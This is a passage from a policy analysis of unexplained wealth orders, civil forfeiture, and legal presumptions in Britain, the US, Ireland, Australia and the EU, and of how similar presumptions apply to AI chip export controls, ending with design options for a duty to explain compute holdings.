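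A respondent who sends a bad reply is in a better position than one who sends none. Under the Act, someone who "purports to comply" has not failed to comply, as long as they address every requirement. Even a thin or implausible answer that does so prevents the presumption from arising, and the authority has to prove its case, although it can use the answer as evidence. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Unexplained Wealth Order and Interim Freezing Order obtained by CPS* (2026) says that the order "essentially flips the burden of proof", which is accurate only for people who don't answer.

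A recovery claim can also fail because property stops being recoverable once someone buys it honestly, for value and without notice of its origin. The timing of notice mattered in a dispute over payments from Sorare, a fantasy-football company, to England's Premier League. Mondaq's *Premier League Account Freezing Order Extended* reports that the league had received £17.5 million by July 2024, when Sorare told it about criminal charges of providing unlicensed gambling. The NCA accepted that the defence probably protected those earlier payments. A court kept about £10 million of later payments frozen because the league by then had reason to doubt where the money came from. The case against Sorare continues, so the money may still prove lawful.

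### The British cases

When Parliament created UWOs, the government expected about 20 investigations a year to use them. *Targeting the Untouchables* (2025), a study by the British campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, counted eight such investigations in the first seven years. Four succeeded and recovered an estimated £43.1 million.

According to the government's *Unexplained wealth orders annual report 2024 to 2025* (2026), authorities applied for five orders in the year to 14 May 2025 and obtained all five. Jarvis (2026), then the security minister, told Parliament that the NCA obtained four and the SFO one. The official figures count orders, not investigations, and one investigation can produce several orders.

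The first unexplained wealth order, in 2018, concerned Zamira Hajiyeva, the wife of a jailed Azerbaijani banker. She gave no reasonable explanation for how she had paid for a London house worth more than £14 million and a golf club in Ascot, according to the NCA's account in LBC's *£1.9m yacht among £50m in assets frozen from two British nationals*. She forfeited both in 2024.

The agency's worst defeat came in 2020. The year before, it had obtained orders over three London homes, reportedly worth £80 million in total (Kingsley Napley, *Unexplained Wealth Orders discharged*, 2020). It believed that Rakhat Aliyev, a former Kazakh official who had since died, had bought them with criminal money. The respondents were Andrew Baker, three foundations and a company (Gross, *Unexplained Wealth Order setback for the National Crime Agency*, 2020). The Law Gazette (2020) reports that the homes were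 held for the benefit of Aliyev's son and the son's mother, a Kazakh politician.

In April 2020 the High Court discharged all three orders. It found that the NCA had not properly followed up obvious lines of enquiry and had made unreliable assumptions about who paid for the homes, according to 36 Group's *National Crime Agency v Baker* (2023). The court also held that using offshore companies or trusts, however complex, is not by itself a reason to suspect wrongdoing. People use them for privacy, tax planning and inheritance as well as for hiding stolen money.

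In *Latest UWO judgment shows that the checks and balances built into the* (2020), the law firm CMS argued that the judgment exposed no flaw in the law. A judge can grant an order on fairly weak evidence because the respondent can later ask the court to reconsider, as it did in this case. This is a fair defence of the procedure, but using it was expensive. Clancy (2020), in *Proving the Dough*, cites a newspaper report that a £1.5 million legal bill had forced a rethink of the orders. The order against Younis in June 2023 was the NCA's first since 2020.

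Under the 2022 reform, a court can order an authority to pay the other side's costs only if the authority acted unreasonably, dishonestly or improperly. This limit applies to the first application and to challenges to an order or its freeze (Better Regulation, *Limits on costs orders in relation to unexplained wealth orders*). Spotlight on Corruption largely credits this protection for the recent rise in orders. The government's report also mentions it, along with the NCA's growing experience.

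Another reason for the rise is a money-laundering case in Singapore. At least five recent orders concern people linked to it, including the woman in the GKC case, who acquired £6 million of assets at the ages of 19 and 21 while in Britain on a student visa. She argued that the NCA should have questioned the solicitors who handled her property purchases and obtained confirmation from foreign police, but the court disagreed. An authority must follow obvious leads, as the Baker judgment requires, but it doesn't have to try every other method before asking the owner. It can also rely on press reports about foreign trials if it is candid about their limits.

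A UWO can also lead to a settlement. Mansoor Hussain, a Leeds businessman whom the NCA suspected of money laundering, replied to an order with a very large number of documents. The agency used them to find other assets, so when he settled in 2020 he handed over about £10 million of property, more than the order had covered.

The agreement didn't bind other people with claims on the property. Abigail Katung, a local politician, had agreed in 2015 to buy one of the houses for £1 million and paid about £400,000. The National Crime Agency's *NCA recovers property from former Lord Mayor of Leeds* (2026) says there is no suggestion that she knew of the seller's alleged crimes. The High Court rejected her claim in 2025, partly because she produced very few documents about the source of her deposit. Most of the money had come from Nigeria through an informal transfer system. The agency took possession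 of the house in 2026, more than five years after Hussain had given it up.

The SFO's first unexplained wealth order, in 2025, concerned Claire Schools, the former wife of a man convicted of a £100 million fraud. Mondaq's *Unexplained Wealth Orders* puts the estimated value of her Lake District house at about £1.5 million. Jarvis's *Unexplained Wealth Orders* (2026) reports that it sold for £1.1 million. That was about 1% of the fraud and more than a third of the £2.98 million of criminal property that the SFO recovered in 2025–26, a total reported in Mondaq's *The SFO Publishes Its 2025-26 Annual Report* (2026). The SFO used the rule on connected persons to reach an asset in someone else's name when the fraudster was already in prison.

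On 18 March 2026 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) obtained its first unexplained wealth order, covering 85 London properties worth more than £81 million. The respondents are a Chinese national and several associated British companies. Nobody has charged him with a crime, and no outcome was publicly known as of early December. The CPS's *CPS secures its second-ever Unexplained Wealth Order against British nationals* describes another order, from October 2026, covering about £50 million of assets, including a yacht and properties in France, Spain and Portugal. Enforcing a British freeze on a house in Portugal may well require help from a Portuguese court.

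British companies are easier targets than the foundations in the Baker case because they have to report their owners. Haika Xu, a suspect in the Singapore case, bought 16 London flats for £24.7 million without mortgages, through two companies set up for the purpose. A company created to buy flats has no earlier income, so almost any purchase it makes will look unexplained until someone traces the money to its owner. After receiving an order in June 2026, Xu settled instead of answering. According to the National Crime Agency's *Two more suspected international money launderers lose £55m to the NCA* (2026), the agency will sell the flats and keep 75% of the proceeds, plus £1.2 million of rent. Xu will get the rest, minus the costs of sale. Haijin Su, whom a Singapore court convicted, also surrendered 75% of his frozen assets in Britain.

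At the purchase price, Xu's quarter of the flats would be worth about £6 million. Spotlight on Corruption objects that suspects in such settlements keep part of the money, admit nothing and avoid having the evidence heard in public. The NCA replies that settling saves years of litigation and frees its officers for other cases. Settling probably got the agency more than it could have expected from going to court only if its evidence was weak, and outsiders can't judge that because the evidence was never tested.

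Alleged victims may struggle to protect their interests during an investigation. In November 2025 the High Court froze £29.1 million in accounts belonging to two British companies, Chameleon Capital Holdings and Club 365. The money had come from a €45 million transfer by Enspire Investments, which says it is the victim of a fraud. According to Spotlight on Corruption's *Dubai-based investment firm claims victim status in £30 million dirty money case* (2026), Enspire worried that the NCA suspected it of taking part. It asked to join the proceedings and see the agency's evidence.

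The court refused and ordered Enspire to pay about £37,000 in costs, according to Solicitors Journal's *NCA v Chameleon Capital Holdings* (2026). Enspire can still ask the court to change or lift the freeze, and the court must hear from Enspire before changing or lifting it at someone else's request. Enspire can also claim the money as its own in a later civil recovery case, but until then it has to wait without seeing the evidence.

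### Sums frozen and sums recovered

The official statistics for the year to March 2026 cover England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The figures below combine the government's *Summary of latest statistics* (2026) with its more detailed *Proceeds of crime recovered* (2026).

| Route | Frozen or seized | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Confiscation after a conviction | £677.0 million | £150.9 million |
| Forfeiture of cash, bank accounts and some valuables | £376.4 million | £155.9 million |
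| Civil recovery in the High Court | £431.7 million in interim freezes, £182.7 million in other freezes | £38.5 million |

The government's headline total of £1.1 billion in "denied" assets covers only the first two rows. Adding the civil recovery freezes would bring it to almost £1.7 billion, but some assets may be counted twice, because an authority can replace an interim freeze with a longer property freezing order over the same assets, as the NCA did in the Chameleon case.

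The £38.5 million recovered is about 9% of the interim freezes, but this isn't a success rate because most of the money recovered in any year comes from assets frozen earlier, and many civil recovery cases never involve a UWO. A longer period gives a better comparison. Spotlight on Corruption calculates that authorities froze £6.8 billion by all routes between 2018 and 2025 and recovered £1.9 billion, or 28%. Cases with UWOs contributed only 2.3% of the money recovered.

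Ordinary forfeiture has produced much more. Authorities recovered 67% of the cash they seized over those seven years, but only 29% of the money they froze in bank accounts. A bank balance is more likely to belong to a business with lawyers and invoices, while someone carrying £50,000 in cash may prefer not to explain it in court.

The value of assets under investigation through UWOs rose from £1.8 million in 2024–25 to £451.5 million in 2025–26. The CPS's London properties, Haijin Su's assets, the GKC case and the Chameleon accounts total about £161 million, so most of the increase comes from cases the authorities have said little about. A few large cases could easily reverse the trend.

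The two settlements of November 2026 would bring the known total from these orders to roughly £98 million since 2018, once the agency has sold the assets. That is more than twice the total in Spotlight on Corruption's study, but less than a quarter of what authorities were investigating with UWOs in one year. Some of the frozen property will turn out to be lawful, and returning it shouldn't count as a failure. The figures don't distinguish those cases from ones in which the owner was guilty but the evidence was too weak.

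### Civil forfeiture in the United States

American federal law has no equivalent of a UWO. The government instead sues the property, as in *United States v. One Tyrannosaurus Bataar Skeleton*, a 2012 action over a fossil that a dealer had imported with false customs papers. The owner isn't the defendant and has to come forward to claim the property.

The Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000 sets the procedure for most federal cases. An agency that seizes property must generally notify the owner within 60 days. The owner then has at least 35 days to file a claim. If someone files one, the government has 90 days to start a court case or return the property. If nobody does, the agency can usually keep cash of any amount, and most other property worth up to $500,000, without involving a judge. Houses and land always require a court case.

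In court, the government must prove that the law allows it to take the property. The standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, which is roughly the same as in British civil recovery. Property can be forfeited if it is the proceeds of a crime or was used to commit one. For property used in a crime, the government must show a "substantial connection" between the property and the crime, such as a van carrying drugs every week. It is not enough that a dealer once drove a van to the supermarket.

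Even if the government proves this, an owner can keep the property by proving innocence. Someone who owned it at the time of the crime must show that they didn't know about the crime or did everything reasonable to stop it once they found out. Someone who acquired it later must show that they paid for it and had no reasonable cause to think it was forfeitable. A buyer who paid $20,000 in cash for a boat worth $90,000 would struggle to show that they had no such cause.

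The Constitution does not require an innocent-owner defence. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a car in which a man had met a prostitute, although his wife owned half of the car and had not known about the meeting. Four years later, Congress wrote a uniform innocent-owner defence into federal law.

An American owner has no general duty to explain the property before the government acts, but someone who contests a forfeiture has to answer questions about it. They can refuse if the answers might incriminate them. Because the case is civil, the court may hold that refusal against them, though it will usually want other evidence too.

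### Ireland, Australia and the European Union

i-law's *Criminal Finances Act 2017* describes Ireland and Australia as early adopters of UWOs, though their procedures differ from the British one. Ireland passed its law in August 1996, less than six weeks after criminals murdered Veronica Guerin, a journalist who had reported on drug gangs. The Criminal Assets Bureau, which brings police, tax and welfare officials together, can ask the High Court to freeze property that it believes came from crime.

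The court may accept a senior officer's belief about the property's origin as evidence if the officer has reasonable grounds. Once the bureau has made a case, the respondent has to satisfy the court that it is wrong. The court can also order the respondent to list their property and income. Unlike a British UWO, this order is part of the case to take the property, so the bureau doesn't have to bring a separate claim. Under the original Act, the state normally had to wait seven years before it could dispose of the property.

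Australia's federal law, from 2010, covers a person's whole fortune instead of particular assets:

unexplained wealth = total wealth − lawfully acquired wealth

If a man has 5 million Australian dollars and can show a lawful source for 1.5 million, the court can order him to pay the remaining 3.5 million. Authorities need reasonable grounds to suspect that his wealth exceeds what he lawfully acquired, and he then has to prove that it didn't come from certain offences. Because the order is for a sum of money, investigators don't need to trace criminal income to a particular house or account. Western Australia had already gone further in 2000 with a law that doesn't require the state to show any link to a crime.

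The European Union chose a narrower rule. Its 2024 directive on asset recovery and confiscation required member states to allow confiscation of unexplained wealth under national law by 23 November 2026. Many already had such laws, and in December it was too early to judge how the rest had carried out the directive.

Under the directive, courts must be able to take property that investigators identify during a criminal investigation, even when the other kinds of confiscation are unavailable. The court must be satisfied that the property came from crimes committed within a criminal organisation and that those crimes could bring substantial economic benefit. It can consider whether the property is far too valuable for the owner's lawful income, whether it has a plausible lawful source, and whether the owner has links to organised criminals. The directive protects third parties who acted in good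 faith. It doesn't require countries to create a British-style unexplained wealth order or to presume anything when an owner stays silent.

| System | What the state must show | What the owner must then show |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, no reply to a UWO | The conditions for the order, and a failure to comply without a reasonable excuse | That the property is not recoverable |
| Britain, after a reply | That the property probably came from unlawful conduct | Nothing automatically, but the reply can be used as evidence |
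| United States | That the property probably came from a crime or had a substantial connection with one | Innocence, to use the innocent-owner defence |
| Ireland | Evidence of a criminal origin, which can include an officer's belief | That the property did not come from crime |
| Australia (federal) | Reasonable grounds to suspect wealth beyond what was lawfully acquired | That the wealth did not come from certain offences |
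| EU directive | That the property came from organised crime | Nothing under the directive |

### Rights objections and the courts' answers

Critics argue that making an owner prove where property came from violates the presumption of innocence. Courts have mostly answered that this presumption protects people from criminal punishment, whereas a recovery case only decides who keeps the property. Ireland's Supreme Court accepted that reasoning in 2001. In 2011 Britain's Supreme Court applied the civil standard of proof against David Gale, even though a Portuguese court had acquitted him of drug trafficking.

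The European Court of Human Rights has also allowed states to shift the burden of proof to the owner, within limits. In *Gogitidze v. Georgia* (2015), it allowed Georgia to take property that a former official and his family couldn't account for with their lawful income. But in *Todorov v. Bulgaria* (2021), it ruled against Bulgaria in several cases because the national courts had not shown a sufficient link between the property and a crime. A gap between income and wealth can therefore be strong evidence, but a government that relies on it alone risks losing before the Court.

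A UWO can damage the respondent's reputation because many readers of a headline about suspected money laundering will not notice that the case is civil. The respondent in the GKC case asked the High Court to keep her name secret and compared her position to that of a suspect in a criminal investigation. The court refused, emphasising that a UWO involves no finding of guilt and saying that the public had a strong interest in open reporting of court cases.

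Requiring an explanation could also force someone to provide evidence against themselves. British law therefore bars prosecutors from using the explanation against the person in most criminal trials. Exceptions include trials for lying in the explanation and proceedings to confiscate property after a conviction. Hajiyeva argued that her order violated her privilege against self-incrimination, but the Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 2020.

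The protection is weaker for someone who faces prosecution abroad, because a British statute can't stop a foreign court from using a statement it obtains. Xu, who is still wanted in Singapore, had an obvious reason to settle without answering, whether or not he could have explained how he paid for the flats, so his silence is poor evidence about where the money came from.

A freeze affects the owner's right to property from the first day. The three freezes in the Baker case lasted about 11 months before the court discharged them. An owner who suffers a loss from an interim freeze can claim compensation, but generally only if the authority was in serious default, and an honest mistake may not qualify.

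The 2022 reform of legal costs made this worse for innocent owners by moving the expense of a failed order from the authority to the person who successfully challenged it. A billionaire can afford a £1.5 million legal bill, but the threshold for an order is £50,000, and someone with a £300,000 flat may have to settle even with a good explanation. Spotlight on Corruption welcomes the Crime and Policing Act 2026 for extending similar protection for authorities to all civil recovery cases. Many of the Act's changes to proceeds of crime law took effect on 29 June, according to *POCA Advisory Issue 3* (Clare and Clifford, 2026). A fairer rule would protect authorities from costs when they apply for an order but let owners who win recover their costs.

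American owners have the same problem with much smaller sums. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against civil forfeiture, found that the median cash forfeiture was about $1,300 in the 21 states with usable data. Hiring a lawyer to recover $1,300 makes no sense, so a lack of claims is weak evidence that owners were guilty. The Supreme Court limited how much states can take in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), when it held that the constitutional ban on excessive fines applies to them. Police in that case had seized a $42,000 car over a small drug sale. But in *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the Court decided that owners have no right to a separate early hearing on whether police can keep a car while the forfeiture case is pending.

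Civil forfeiture creates a conflict of interest when the agencies that take property also keep the proceeds. In the United States, the federal government can give local police up to 80% of the proceeds from a case they helped with. A police force with a tight budget has a reason to choose targets by how much cash they carry.

Britain also shares recovered money, and paid law-enforcement bodies £129.6 million in 2025–26, about 38% of what they recovered that year. The government's *Asset Recovery Incentivisation Scheme* lists the courts service, which enforces confiscation orders, among the recipients. British agencies complain that they get too little. After one recovery of £54 million, the NCA was entitled to £23.3 million but could keep only £8.3 million, because Treasury rules require agencies to spend the money in the same year.

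Taylor (2026), in *Increasing asset recovery shows investment in tackling dirty money pays off*, proposes pooling the receipts in a fund for fighting economic crime. Investigators would get steadier budgets, and if the fund paid out according to need, no agency would profit directly from the property it chose to pursue. Paying each agency a share of its own recoveries would preserve the conflict of interest. A High Court judge has to approve every UWO and can reject a weak application, but has no say over the cases that an agency decided were not worth the money.

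## Seizure and legal presumptions already applied to chips

In most American forfeiture cases, the government must prove that the property is forfeitable, but unlawful exports are an exception. When Congress rewrote the forfeiture rules in 2000, it exempted customs forfeitures and those under a 1917 law on illegal exports, so an older customs procedure still governs both. The government only has to show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that someone was exporting the goods unlawfully. The owner must then prove that the goods are not forfeitable. Some chip owners therefore already carry the burden of proof, though they have to justify a shipment, not the source of their wealth.

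### How the United States takes chips

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS agents inspect, detain and seize items that they believe are about to leave the country in breach of export controls. Detention is temporary. Officers hold the shipment while they check whether it needs a licence, and release it if the papers are in order. Three laws cover most forfeitures of chips:

| Law | What the government can take | What it must show | What a claimant must show |
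|---|---|---|---|
| The 1917 law on illegal exports | Arms and "other articles", and the vehicle carrying them | Probable cause to believe in a past or planned unlawful export | That the goods are not forfeitable |
| Customs law on unlawful exports | The goods, or their value or proceeds | Probable cause | That the goods are not forfeitable |
| Export Control Reform Act, after a conviction | The offender's interest in the goods, and the proceeds | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | A better claim than the offender's, or an honest purchase |

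The $500,000 limit on forfeiting goods without a judge applies here too, though a claimant must also post a small bond. At $40,000 per chip, that limit covers 12 chips, so forfeiting most of the shipments in the smuggling cases would require a judge.

An innocent owner of seized chips is in a weak position. Suppose a Texas company leases 64 chips to a customer, who tries to ship them to Shenzhen as "computer parts". The innocent-owner defence that Congress created in 2000 doesn't cover customs forfeitures. The company can ask the agency to return the chips, but the agency has discretion to refuse. If prosecutors instead convict the customer and seek forfeiture under the 2018 Act, the company can go to court and show that the chips were never the customer's.

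In the Gatekeeper investigation, the government reported seizing more than $50 million of Nvidia hardware and cash, about half the value that prosecutors say they kept in the country. Suppliers presumably cancelled or took back some of the rest. In a Florida case from November 2025, prosecutors say agents stopped the export of ten H100 supercomputers and 50 separate H200 chips, after 400 older chips had gone to China.

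No public account of what finally happened to these chips was known in early December 2026. The government can generally keep forfeited property for official use or sell it. Customs law also allows a sale before the case ends if the goods would lose much of their value in storage, as AI chips would during a three-year case. The owner's claim then applies to the proceeds of the sale.

None of this helps much once the chips have left. American agents can't seize the servers that allegedly reached China in the Super Micro case, and may be able to seize only the proceeds.

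Countries along the route therefore need powers of their own. In July 2025 Malaysia announced that American AI chips needed a permit to leave or pass through the country. It relied on its Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires anyone with reasonable grounds to suspect a restricted use to notify the authorities 30 days before the goods move. Under Malaysia's Customs Act, seized goods become the state's if nobody is prosecuted and nobody claims them within a month. If someone does claim them, a court returns them unless it finds proof of an offence. Some rules differ for free zones, so the owner of the 30 servers that customs found at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026 may face a different procedure.

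### The presumption at the foundry

A seizure depends on someone noticing a suspicious shipment. BIS has tried to move scrutiny earlier, to the foundries that manufacture chips designed by other companies. The largest foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, inside a Huawei AI processor, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the resulting BIS rule as a response to Chinese firms' use of shell companies and intermediary designers.

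The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) bases the presumption on a chip's manufacturing process and its number of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The bureau had found that a foundry often can't tell how powerful a finished chip will be, because the customer's contract may forbid it to analyse the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. But the foundry knows which process it used, and whoever packages the chip can estimate the number of transistors.

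The presumption covers logic chips made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or smaller, as well as those with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat on it. A foundry or packaging company must presume that such a chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres. Under the 2025 version, it could overcome the presumption in any of three ways:

- The designer was "approved" or "authorised".
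- The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed places, and attested that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company gave the same attestation.

The limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips use) rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm, and 24 approved packaging companies. A designer from Taiwan or a listed partner country could be authorised if it agreed to let the foundry report on it every quarter. Designers headquartered in China, or with a parent there, could be neither approved nor authorised. After 13 April 2026, a designer could be authorised only if it had applied for approval, and that status expired 180 days after the application.

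The transistor count is an estimate:

transistors = transistors per square millimetre × area of the die

The transistor count assumes the highest density the process allows, so a designer can't lower it by leaving space empty. The packager adds up the counts for all the dies in the package, so splitting a chip into smaller dies doesn't avoid the limit either. For example, at 140 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 200 square millimetres counts as 28 billion transistors, just below the limit, but two of them in one package count as 56 billion.

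### One phone chip in 2025 and 2026

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs a phone processor, TSMC makes it with that same process, and the die measures 110 square millimetres:

140 million × 110 = 15.4 billion transistors

In March 2025, TSMC has to presume that a chip it makes for a Chinese designer is a data-centre chip. Because the designer is Chinese, its own attestation can't overcome the presumption. But an approved company packages the chip in Taiwan and attests that it has about 15.4 billion transistors, roughly half the limit. That overcomes the presumption, so TSMC can ship the chip without a licence for advanced AI chips.

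In December 2026 the designer orders another batch with the same design, factory, packaging company and count. But the November 2026 rule has removed both attestation routes for designers in certain countries. According to National Law Review, these are the countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, and the five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Either the designer's location or its ultimate parent's headquarters is enough to trigger the restriction, so a Chinese group could not avoid it by moving its design team to Munich. TSMC must now treat the phone chip as an AI chip and get a licence.

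If an independent German company had designed the chip, the attestation would still work.

For companies like the Shanghai designer, the presumption has become a licence requirement. In 2025 it put the burden of proof on whoever could most easily establish the facts, and that party could overcome it by doing so. Now an accurate transistor count from the packager makes no difference. The Bureau of Industry and Security defends the change as giving the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. It also had a technical reason to distrust low counts, since it had found in 2025 that chips below its previous warning level of 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limits. But that finding is a better reason to lower the transistor limit than to ignore the count.

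The effects came quickly. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that TSMC is halting some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has an American licence. That would leave Chinese designers mostly with 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are far less suitable for AI. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* relays a Financial Times report that Samsung has paused deliveries too. An industry source expects Washington to approve licences for phone chips, but slowly.

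Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* describes the presumption as new, although it dates from January 2025. The rule covers processes that are about ten years old and also produce chips for televisions and cars, according to the article. It also cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had held back shipments for some non-Chinese designers. The expiry of authorised status may be part of the reason. Under the 2025 timetable, a designer that applied in mid-May 2026 and was still waiting for an answer would have lost its status about a week before the new rule took effect.

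Some allies are also worse off. Holland & Knight single out Israel, whose designers can't become authorised and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. BIS expected the 2025 rule to add only 375 licence applications a year. It now has to decide about a large share of the world's phone makers, and the foundries have good reason to stop shipping until it does. Morrison Foerster note a 30-day allowance for qualifying shipments already in transit.

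### Huawei's Ascend chips

The foundry presumption applies before a chip reaches its buyer, but in May 2025 BIS issued guidance aimed at people who buy or use Chinese AI chips, especially Huawei's Ascend processors. Lichtenbaum (2025), a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, explains the guidance's reasoning in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*.

American export rules cover many foreign products made with American technology. According to BIS, Chinese factories probably can't make chips this powerful without American software or equipment, or foreign equipment based on American technology. Making them would therefore have required a licence, especially if a company on the Entity List had designed or ordered them. BIS rarely grants such licences, so it concludes that the chips were probably made in breach of its rules.

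The consequences come from General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone from buying, selling, financing, storing, using or servicing an item they know was involved in a breach. As under the data-centre rule, being aware of a high probability of a breach counts as knowledge, so BIS gave the whole industry that knowledge by announcing that a breach was likely. BIS did the same in 2022 when it listed aircraft flown into Russia, which made it risky to refuel or repair them anywhere.

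Before using an Ascend chip, a company should confirm with its supplier that BIS authorised both the transfer of the production technology from the designer to the factory and the transfer of the finished chip from the factory to the designer or another supplier. Few customers could obtain evidence of this, because Huawei would have to disclose how it makes its most sensitive product to help them comply with rules the US government uses to try to stop its production.

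The guidance is less unfair than this makes it sound, because BIS issues the licences and knows whether it granted one. If it did not, the customer has no proof of a licence because none exists. The prior assumption that the chip needed a licence at all is weaker, because it depends on which machines and software the factory used, and neither the customer nor BIS may be able to establish that.

BIS officials have also told companies that supplying a part for someone else's Ascend server, or updating software that supports the chip, could break the prohibition. Lichtenbaum doubts the legal basis for this, since the supplier of a part arguably isn't using or servicing the chip. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American rules, then softened the wording. China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who helped enforce the guidance could be breaking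 Chinese law. A multinational with offices in both countries may therefore face legal risk whatever it does, and the easiest course is to avoid the chips, which was the purpose of the guidance.

### Goods from Xinjiang

The United States has applied a much broader presumption to imports since June 2022. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, customs officers presume that anything made wholly or partly in the Xinjiang region of western China, or by a company on the Act's list, is the product of forced labour. Such goods can't enter the country. The Act affects products as varied as tomatoes and solar panels, whose silicon often comes from Xinjiang.

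An importer can show that the goods have no connection to Xinjiang or a listed company, so that the presumption doesn't apply. Or it can accept the connection and prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than more likely than not, that the goods were made without forced labor. For this second option, it must also have followed the government's guidance on checking suppliers and answered every question from customs.

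For a solar panel, customs may ask for purchase orders, invoices, proof of payment, transport papers and production records at every stage, from quartz to silicon to wafer to cell to finished panel. The quantities have to match. If a factory bought 100 tonnes of silicon from an acceptable source but its output required 150, the importer has to account for the other 50. This is especially hard when a factory mixes silicon from several suppliers.

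By August 2025 customs had stopped more than 16,000 shipments worth about $3.7 billion for review and released several thousand of them, typically after importers showed the goods had no link to Xinjiang. For goods with a confirmed link, the presumption is in practice close to a ban. In the law's first two years, customs is not known to have accepted any importer's proof that goods from the region were made without forced labour. Independent auditors can't work freely in Xinjiang, so even a factory that uses no forced labour would struggle to prove it.

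The releases show that companies can trace complicated goods through many stages when access to the American market depends on it. Many companies changed suppliers instead, which also served the law's purpose. The number of releases doesn't measure how accurate the presumption is, because some of those shipments should never have been stopped, and some importers' paperwork may have made their suppliers look better than they were.

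### A fixed trigger and a place to apply it

| Measure | What triggers it | Where it applies | Result if nobody rebuts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry rule | The manufacturing process | The foundry or packaging plant | No shipment without a licence |
| Ascend guidance | The type of chip | Any dealing with the chip | Possible penalties for the user |
| Xinjiang law | Place of origin, or a listed maker | The American border | No entry |
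| British wealth order, no reply | A judge's order against one person | A later court case | The state can take the property |

A foundry knows before it accepts an order that a 5-nanometre chip will trigger the presumption, so it can collect the evidence in advance. The owner of a London flat can't know in 2026 that a judge will ask about the purchase in 2034, when the bank may have destroyed its records and the seller may be dead. With a fixed trigger, the authority also doesn't have to show that it has reason to suspect a particular person. The case over the Aliyev family's London homes failed on that requirement.

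The foundry rule's disadvantage is that it catches many innocent people, since it covers millions of phone chips that nobody suspects. A judge who grants a wealth order, by contrast, has looked at some evidence about the respondent. The foundry rule's breadth is tolerable while an honest company can clear itself easily, as the packager's attestation allowed in 2025, but much harder to defend once that route has closed.

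Officials can withhold permission for goods to cross the border. An importer whose solar panels are detained wants to sell them soon, so it has to act, while customs can wait. Losing a sale is also less severe than losing property. An importer that can't satisfy customs can usually send the goods to another country, and a foundry that can't get a licence still has its factory. Someone who ignores a British wealth order may lose the asset, which is a good reason to require the extra judge.

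The Ascend guidance specifies what triggers it, but it doesn't depend on chips crossing a US border. A data centre in Shenzhen can install 10,000 Ascend chips without an American official ever seeing them, and the guidance affects it mainly through suppliers and customers who do business with the United States.

Much of the trade in smuggled Nvidia chips has the same difficulty. If one company in Johor sells 500 chips to another in the same city, the sale may need an American licence, but the chips don't go through customs and the foundry made them long before the sale. A wealth order could in principle reach those chips because it is directed at the person who holds them, but only after an authority had found the chips and had reason to suspect their owner.

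## Whether a duty to explain would work for compute holdings

The case for a duty to explain AI chip holdings still rests only on analogy. As of early December 2026, no government was known to have used an unexplained wealth order against a compute holding. Technical research offers little legal guidance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements through hardware, assesses technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

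Britain might not need a new law. Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, the High Court can make an order about "any property" worth more than £50,000, and the Act's provisions on these orders don't exclude computer hardware. Two chips would exceed that threshold at £30,000 each, which is close to the $40,000 in the CNAS proposal. However, questions designed for houses and bank accounts might not reveal much about a cluster.

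### The choices a legislature would face

The right-hand column below is one possible design, not a published proposal.

| Choice | British wealth order | Possible version for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | £50,000 | A number of chips, counted across a whole corporate group |
| Grounds for suspicion | Too little known income, or signs of unlawful conduct, plus a link to serious crime or foreign public office | A mismatch in the records, such as chips that the seller shipped to someone else |
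| Who must answer | Whoever holds or effectively controls the property, and sometimes a company officer | The operator and the title-holder, each for its own interest |
| Documents | Whatever the court specifies | The chain of sale for each chip, proof of payment, and evidence of the site |
| Time to reply | Set by the court | 28 days, or longer for records that other companies hold |
| Result of silence | The court presumes that the state can recover the property | The same presumption, but only after a warning and a second deadline |

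The size threshold should be much higher than £50,000. A threshold that low would cover a university laboratory with two chips. The 758 H100s in the November 2026 rule would be worth about £23 million at £30,000 each. Counting chips is also better than setting a price, because a chip loses value as it ages but still computes as fast as when it was new.

Clancy points out that the holder of an asset may be the only person who knows how they got it, which is a good reason to make the holder explain. This is less true of chips, because Nvidia and the server assemblers have sales records. An authority should ask these companies first, and go to the holder when the records no longer show where the chips went.

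Complicated ownership would be a poor trigger for a duty to explain. The Baker judgment's caution about it applies even more strongly to AI chips than to London houses, because investors routinely buy chips through companies created for that purpose.

Courts have set different deadlines for replying to unexplained wealth orders. The Serious Fraud Office's first order gave the respondent 28 days, according to JD Supra's *First unexplained wealth order may provide a welcome boost*, while the Crown Prosecution Service's two orders allowed three months. A data centre should be able to find its own invoices within 28 days, but getting records from a reseller in another country could take much longer.

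### A company with £20 million and £60 million of chips

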